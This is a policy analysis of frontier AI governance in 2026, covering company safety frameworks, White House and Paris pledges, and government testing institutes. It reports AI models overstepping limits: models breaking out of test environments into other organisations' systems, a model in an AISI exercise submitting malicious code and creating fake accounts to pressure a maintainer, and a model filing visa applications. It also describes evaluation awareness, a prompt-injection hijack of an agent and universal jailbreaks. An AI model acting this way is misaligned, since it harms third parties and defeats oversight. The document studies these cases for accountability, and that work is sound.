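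Anthropic showed real restraint, at real expense, in its own summer pause, but it was responding to an accident rather than to a test result it had agreed in advance to act on. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return.

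### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also made its best-known decision to hold back a model outside its framework. In April 2026 it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview for general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was better at finding flaws in practice.

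No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the restriction. The four thresholds in version 3.4 cover known biological or chemical weapons, novel biological or chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None concerns hacking, and the changelog doesn't show that a hacking threshold was removed since the February rewrite. OpenAI's framework does track cybersecurity, and under it the same leap could have required the company to add safeguards before release. So Anthropic's management appears to have decided on the restriction separately from its policy.

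On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. For this release, the framework still required protection against weapons misuse and a published analysis of any significantly more capable model, but it set no standard for deciding when the hacking safeguards were good enough. The new safeguards favoured release, but so did Anthropic's commercial interest, because the company had gone about two months without general sales of its strongest kind of model.

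An unwritten judgement can be better than a written rule, and here it covered a danger the rules had missed. But because it was unwritten, outsiders had nothing to hold the company to in June.

### Crossing the AI research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its most serious thresholds, which concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for progress to run, or be expected to run, at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's gain. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

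Anthropic had changed this definition in July. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual rate. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not be met under the revised definition. Critics could fairly have suspected the company of making the threshold harder for itself to reach.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic would hardly have volunteered this to investors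 if it had only wanted to escape its own rules, although securities law may have encouraged it to be frank.

The framework then required little that would slow the company down. At this threshold Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work, and publish its findings subject to outside review, but it does not have to stop. It is unclear whether the outside review was even required, because that duty applies only when a report covers a model above the threshold. The day before its filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was not above it.

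Three weeks later Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers improved, Constantin reports. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had caused it. He presented it as a first step towards the law he wants Congress to pass. The threshold may have influenced him, but he was not carrying out a commitment in the policy.

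### Who can overrule Anthropic's management

Under the policy, the chief executive and an employee make the decisions and then tell the board and the Trust, which could check them in two ways. Both must approve a Risk Report when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals are dangerous anyway. The Trust can also replace directors, who can replace the chief executive.

Anthropic set out the second power in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) explains that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in it for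 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

This arrangement protects management from investors who want faster releases better than it protects the public from management. Amodei is one of the founders, so he belongs to the group with the majority vote. The Trust's main power over him is indirect: it can elect new directors, but changing a company's course that way takes months, while a release decision may take days. The board must approve changes to the safety policy, but it only has to consult the Trust about them.

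Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. Neither the Trust nor the board is publicly known to have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted, so outsiders can't say whether they would.

### How the idea spread

METR, which has no power over any company, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

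METR offered companies a way to describe their task, which was to name a dangerous ability, test for it, and say beforehand what they would do if they found it. Sørensen and Torfing would call this "framing". A company could adopt that description without admitting that its current models were dangerous. Competition for recruits then gives rivals a reason to do the same, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top".

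Companies most often adopt the less demanding parts of safety frameworks. METR found safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a process for updates in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting a release in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. Even these counts are generous, since a framework could count as having an accountability section and still score zero for internal audit in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. OpenAI wrote its clause on rivals' releases in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic also made its strongest commitments depend on competitors, though there is no evidence that it took the idea from OpenAI.

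No Chinese company was on METR's list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were missing, and so were Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, which had signed the Seoul commitments. The French company Mistral had also signed but had no published framework. Any of these companies may have internal rules. But a rival that publishes no thresholds could lead OpenAI to invoke its clause, and other companies would have trouble proving that the rival's safeguards were good enough to make that unnecessary.

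### Effective on safeguards, untested on stopping

Safety frameworks have been effective at getting companies to add safeguards. Anthropic's weapons threshold changed how it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's cyber threshold changed how it handled Astra. Frameworks have been at best a partial limit on whether companies build or release a model at all. They led to Risk Reports, an outside review and a public admission that a threshold had been met, but Anthropic's longest delays in 2026 resulted from incidents or its executives' judgement.

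The evidence that companies keep their commitments on safeguards would be weaker if internal records showed that Anthropic had planned to add the same protections to Claude Opus 4 regardless of its policy. The evidence that they keep commitments to stop would be stronger if a company held back a finished model because of a threshold it had set beforehand, while a rival sold an equivalent one. It would also be stronger if Anthropic's board or Trust refused to approve a Risk Report.

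Some of this evidence may arrive soon. OpenAI has said it will revise its framework now that a model may have reached the Critical level, and it could keep or loosen its rule requiring safeguards during such a model's development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That month it must also decide whether its security and alignment work has progressed enough to start training, but it has not published the standard it will use.

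## Do pledges brokered by governments change what companies do?

Governments have brokered several pledges on frontier AI since 2023. A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree to, but it might find one of these pledges harder to drop, because it makes the pledge in public, alongside its rivals, to officials who could later regulate it. The government decides whom to invite, defines the task and provides the publicity, which Sørensen and Torfing would call a mix of institutional design and framing. The companies still decide how to carry out what they signed.

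Pledges appeal to governments because a president can get one quickly, without a vote in the legislature or a staff of engineers. But a government without engineers will struggle to check whether companies kept their promises.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Associated Press described the commitments as meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release (*Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

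The companies made eight commitments. The four closest to frontier safety were to test models before release with outside help, share information about risks with governments and one another, let outsiders report flaws, and protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They also promised to describe publicly what their models can and cannot do, help people recognise AI-generated content, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease.

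The British and South Korean governments obtained a stricter promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

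The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in early February 2025, and xAI published a draft. Competition for recruits doesn't explain why several companies did so within days of one another, though it might explain why companies adopt frameworks in general. In December 2025, METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had frameworks.

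The Seoul promise not to build a dangerous model had less effect. A third of those frameworks set no conditions for halting development, and Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause even though it had signed the Seoul promise. The governments that brokered the Seoul promise had no way to penalize companies for breaking it.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The most detailed check on any of these pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators, looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had met them, and gave each company a percentage score.

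The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something about their security left a good deal out.

These scores describe what companies did in public. A company may protect its weights very well but say little about it, because a security report could help thieves. It could still disclose that an outside firm audits its security, or how many employees can copy the weights, without revealing how to break in. A zero means that the public couldn't confirm that a company had kept its promise, though the company may have kept it.

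The average also combines scores from very different companies. Where the 2023 document mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than the best available at the time. Some of the companies that joined later, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not known for building frontier models, so a low score for one of them is weak evidence about frontier safety.

The study also can't show that the pledge caused the good behaviour it found, because companies tend to sign promises they already keep. OpenAI, for instance, had outsiders test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do this kind of testing. To isolate the effect of signing, a researcher would need scores from before the pledge and scores for similar companies that never signed. If the signatories' average had risen from 40% to 54% while the average for similar non-signatories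 rose from 30% to 41%, the signatories would have gained 14 points, but they would probably have gained 11 of those without signing. Only the other 3 could be credited to the pledge. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so nobody can do this calculation with their figures.

A high score did not guarantee careful operation either. OpenAI scored highest, but its agents attacked outside systems in 2026. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. One test of the pledges that followed is whether they include this provision.

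### The September accord

President Trump published the accord on his social network on 29 September 2026. It has two names. The White House announced it as the Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, but the document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

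1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

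The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models become more capable.

The passage on hacking was a response to recent events. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the signatories had just disclosed such accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models also reached beyond the tests.

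The accord's wording has a weakness. Both the internal team and the outside auditor check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. If a company intends its monitoring to sample one conversation in a thousand, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. The Seoul promise had a similar weakness, since each company chose its own thresholds, but it at least called for companies to publish them.

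#### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The sixth signatory was Elon Musk, and reports differ on which of his companies he signed for. Webindia123, Basu and Mascellino all say xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) calls him "SpaceX's Elon Musk", and an article from December lists SpaceX as the signatory. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so both names refer to the same AI developer. xAI is the business that builds the models, but the independent committee would presumably have to come from SpaceX's board.

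Only four of the seven companies that made the original 2023 commitments signed the White House accord. Microsoft and Amazon were among those that did not. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that all six signatories are American, so no Chinese developer is part of it.

There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that frontier models are very complex and that it is hard to have somebody come in and "get into these models". That is a reasonable description of the government's problem, but it also means the government might not notice a broken promise.

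### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the White House, which published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five dates, which the table shows alongside the four commitments.

| Commitment | Date | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is, and whether it is the same for all six |
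| Internal safety team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must end, and whether anyone will publish the result |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | How quickly it must get a problem fixed, and whether it can stop a release |

The dates make the accord easier to test, because anybody can see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But most of them are for setting things up, so a company could meet every date before an auditor has examined any model. Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so there may be little to audit against for the first few weeks. A company that has only promised to "aim" for a board meeting can also miss the date without breaking its promise.

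The deadlines do not solve the separate problem of whether an auditor can be independent of the company that hires it.

### The task force behind the accord

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, negotiated these dates. Trump announced it on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at its head, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. He and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the accord.

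The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The work on control and accountability could produce the definitions that the accord lacks. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

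The task force has already gone a little beyond the accord, whose four commitments do not include any duty to tell the government about incidents. An Anthropic model still in testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the task force's first "action". Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". One of the vice-chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

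It is hard to know how seriously companies take the warning. The leaders did not name a punishment, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still called the accord "nonbinding" in December. But the companies returned two months later and accepted dates they had avoided in September, a concession that a convener can win by continuing to hold meetings. Another vice-chair, Andrew Ferguson, runs the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving customers. If a company falsely told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC might have a case, even though the accord is voluntary.

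### The Paris Call

A different group of governments brokered the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

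OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both pledges, while Google and Meta have signed only the American one and Microsoft only the French one. Which companies signed each pledge seems to depend partly on which government invited them. The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers, are not part of the Paris Call.

Unlike the accord, the Paris Call includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Such alerts could help developers avoid repeating each other's accidents. The Paris Call is weaker on outside testing, which it promises only "where appropriate", without specifying who decides. It also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

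### Empty promises, or drafts of a law?

Many critics think such pledges achieve nothing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives unsafe decisions. Duball, quoting him, describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes.

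A pledge could even be worse than nothing if it makes a law less likely. Under the shadow of hierarchy, that is a reason for a company to sign. The company gets most of this benefit on the day of the signing, when legislators see it acting. Most of the work comes later, when the threat of a law may have faded. The accord appeared on the same day that senators blocked a bill on mandatory safety reviews, though nothing suggests that the accord caused this. House Speaker Mike Johnson was also discouraging about legislation, telling reporters that consensus was elusive and that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

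Defenders of pledges see them as a step toward law. The accord supports this view, because its signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that "this is a start".

They also have some historical support. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden signed an executive order that turned two of the voluntary commitments into duties. Developers of the largest new models had to tell the government how they had tested the models and protected the weights. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how weak such a duty is if it depends on one president's signature. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework lasted better, and California now requires large developers to have one. It is still hard to give the pledge much credit, because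 Anthropic had published a framework eight months before Seoul, and legislators could have copied the idea directly from the companies.

A pledge may also acquire legal force in court. When judges decide whether a company was careless, they often look at what its industry considers normal practice. Six companies have now signed a statement that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If one of them causes serious harm and never had an auditor, its lawyers will have trouble arguing that a careful developer could do without one. That might worry a company's insurers and board even if the White House never mentions the accord again.

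Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly because they have different promises in mind. The Seoul promise that became law was to publish a document. Legislators can copy that promise into a statute, and officials can check whether companies keep it. The promise not to build a dangerous model mattered more but has fared worse. The accord's requirement for an outside auditor would be easy to turn into law, but someone would have to decide what "operating as intended" should mean before it could become law too.

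### Partial at best, so far

The Seoul promise had a traceable effect on what companies published and when, but none of the known delays or safeguards of the past two years can be traced to it. The effect of the 2023 commitments on decisions about models is unknown, because the best study of them measures disclosure and cannot separate the pledges' effect from what companies would have done anyway. The September accord has so far produced a list of dates and a task force that can ask about them, and it would be unfair to judge it before its first deadline. The Paris Call has produced less, and it will be harder to judge because it sets no dates.

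This verdict would change if a company revealed that it had delayed a model or added a safeguard because of a pledge to a government. Some companies may have done this without disclosing it.

### What to look for in early 2027

The accord's effect will be easiest to see at the companies that had promised least beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to admit outside evaluators, so an auditor at either would be weak evidence that the accord changed anything. An auditor with real access at Meta, Nvidia or xAI would be stronger evidence, if the company had no earlier plan to hire one.

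Several facts should be visible from outside:

- **The auditors' names and tasks.** All six companies should have hired one by 31 December. A company that names its auditor and publishes what the auditor may examine has given others something to check. A statement that it has "engaged an independent firm" has not.
- **New controls in the roadmaps.** A roadmap counts in the accord's favour if it contains a control, with a date, that the company had not already announced in its safety framework.
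- **Standards that a model could fail.** By 31 January each company should have minimum standards. They will matter more if they state a test and a result that would count as failing it, and more still if the six companies adopt the same ones.
- **A board committee that acts.** The minutes will stay private, but a company can say who sits on the committee, whether it met, and whether it ordered any changes.
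- **The response to a missed date.** The task force's 120 days run until 12 February, so it should still be at work when the last deadline passes. If a company is late and the White House publicly names it, the accord has at least a small penalty. If nobody in government comments, the other five will learn that the dates are optional.

The strongest evidence would be an auditor finding a fault in a company's controls before a launch, and the company then postponing the launch or fixing the fault first. Such evidence would take longer to appear.

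## Do government testing institutes influence releases?

Companies that signed these pledges agreed to have outsiders check their work, and government institutes in Britain and the United States already do some of the checking. But their tests do not always affect releases, and a government can change a release without its testing institute's help, as the United States may have done in June 2026.

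### From an agreement to a release

The details vary from company to company, but a voluntary test usually works like this:

1. The company and the institute sign an agreement on access, which normally covers testing both before and after release.
2. The company provides the model. It may switch off some safeguards, so that the testers can measure what the model itself is able to do.
3. The testers measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to get past the safeguards that customers will face.
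4. They report privately to the company, and may test again after a repair.
5. The company decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it as planned.

In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

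One simple measure of a safeguard is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* shows that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. That would discourage a casual user but not a determined group, and the institute found some way around every system it tested. The improvement doesn't prove that the institute influenced the companies, since they have their own staff and their own reasons to strengthen safeguards.

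Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which weakens any tester's evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic figures in which this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

### What the institutes can demand

Both institutes began under the same name, and both governments later took the word "safety" out of it.

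| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | AI Safety Institute, following an executive order of 2023 |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (AISI), from February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by October 2026 |
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce |
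| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Can it demand a model or stop a release? | No | No |

With the British name change, the government narrowed AISI's mission, wanting it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave out bias and free speech. In the United States, the Trump administration presented the American centre's new name as a move away from regulation, and Axios had expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But the centre kept testing models, and at least until 2026 the work of the two institutes changed less than their names.

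Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, identify AISI as a research organisation within a government department. AISI has no more right to inspect an unreleased model than a university does, whereas the EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers. CAISI is in the same position, although its parent department has considerable power, including over exports.

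Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. For instance, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But testing a model that is already public is too late to influence its release.

### Findings that led to a fix

The best-documented cases are from 2025. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic each described problems that government testers had found in their products.

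| Product | What the testers found | What the company did | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's session | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI and CAISI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI sent more than a dozen reports on ways around the safeguards against biological misuse | Made engineering fixes and retrained some of its classifiers | OpenAI |
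| Claude's safeguards against weapons misuse | Government testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Redesigned the safeguards that the attack had exploited | Anthropic |

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined the two flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker takes control of the agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website they were logged into.

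This case is strong evidence of influence because the tester and the company described the same fault and the same repair. Anthropic's case is weaker in that the account comes only from the company, but the change went further. Anthropic rebuilt its defence against a whole type of attack rather than blocking a single one.

However, the companies chose to publish these cases, which make both sides look good. A company would be less eager to describe a finding it had ignored. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims more broadly that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but it gives no examples.

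None of the accounts mentions a postponed launch. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a company that can fix a fault in a day has no need to postpone. But the evidence is therefore about how companies protected their models, and it gives little indication of whether an institute could persuade a company not to release one.

### Tests with no known effect

Other tests show only that an institute had access to the model. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October 2024 release. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published this result about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and nobody reported that it had delayed the release. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December, again without any announced change to the launch.

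It is unknown whether these tests influenced releases, so it would be wrong to call their influence nominal. Anthropic may have changed something privately, or it may have judged the model too weak for a jailbreak to matter much. But the fact that an institute tested a model doesn't show that it influenced any decision. The three agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026 are also evidence only of access until somebody reports a result.

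### An accident during a test

In July 2026 one of AISI's own tests went wrong. Claude Mythos 5 had been given a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the normal hacking safeguards were off and internet access was on, which was AISI's usual practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

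In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack. It submitted malicious code to software that other people rely on, then created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted. AISI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and it no longer enables internet access by default.

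Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, then recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think the situation was simulated.

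The accident came too late to affect the June launch of Mythos 5, but it may have affected what Anthropic did next. One of the two incidents behind the company's summer pause in training involved unauthorised actions by the same model. If that was the accident at AISI, the institute influenced development more through the accident than through its findings.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a separate system for testing models' hacking ability. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, so CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, does not lead the government's main AI testing programme. The three agencies must consult several others, including the Commerce Department through the National Institute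 of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body.

The system has five steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model exceeds the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. A participating developer lets the government examine such a model for up to 30 days.
4. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then get early access so that they can improve their defences.
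5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The order does not make any of this compulsory. The law firm Alston Privacy points out in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance.

The terms became easier for companies during drafting. A draft that the administration rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists the final figure of 30 days as one of two notable changes. The other added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult, so the department that runs CAISI gained even that modest role late in the process.

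Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. However, officials withheld the document, the measures they would use and the date when companies would start, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker might learn from them, but much less reason to hide the date or the procedure.

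The review reportedly covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would fall under the review, with Meta and Nvidia, which are developing open models. Exempting open models is odd, because testing before release matters more for them. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a safeguard after release, but it cannot recall copies of an open one. The exemption does less harm while the best open models are months behind the best closed ones.

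The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments and government agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Another round of assessment would take time, but the Federation thinks the delay is manageable.

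The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because there are none. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on the list as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. An unpublished list lets the government reward companies it likes, regardless of the quality of its testing.

### The releases that the White House restricted

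The government intervened before its framework was in place. About ten days after the order, it sent Anthropic an export control directive that reportedly barred access by any foreign national, and the company withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic may have withdrawn them altogether because it had no reliable way to check every customer's nationality.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the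 company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

These effects are much larger than any fix in 2025, and people on both sides described the effect on GPT-5.6. The connection with testing is less clear. Axios reports that the White House had previewed the model's abilities, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. That suggests an unfinished test can delay a release. But the source gave the model's "Mythos-like" abilities as the reason, and the accounts mention no finding by CAISI. Unless such a finding emerges, the credit belongs to the White House.

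It is also doubtful how voluntary this was. OpenAI executives said at the time that the order's voluntary process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. In July CNBC reported that the government now had to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners, which the companies had previously chosen themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, notes that the White House still called participation voluntary and that CNBC's two sources disagreed. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* insisted that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That describes the order accurately, but it is harder to believe that these decisions rested entirely with a company that had just watched a rival withdraw its best models.

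### Who gets to test first

In September the White House began to influence who could test models as well as who could buy them. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

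The US government gave no formal reply, but a senior official defended the request in comments to Politico. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

By then AISI had already missed a model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had not helped test before release. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The government's request is the most likely explanation for AISI's absence, although nobody has said exactly when the government made it. If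 the policy covered every new model, it is unclear why AISI had seen the earlier ones. US agencies may have finished sooner with those, or they may not have insisted.

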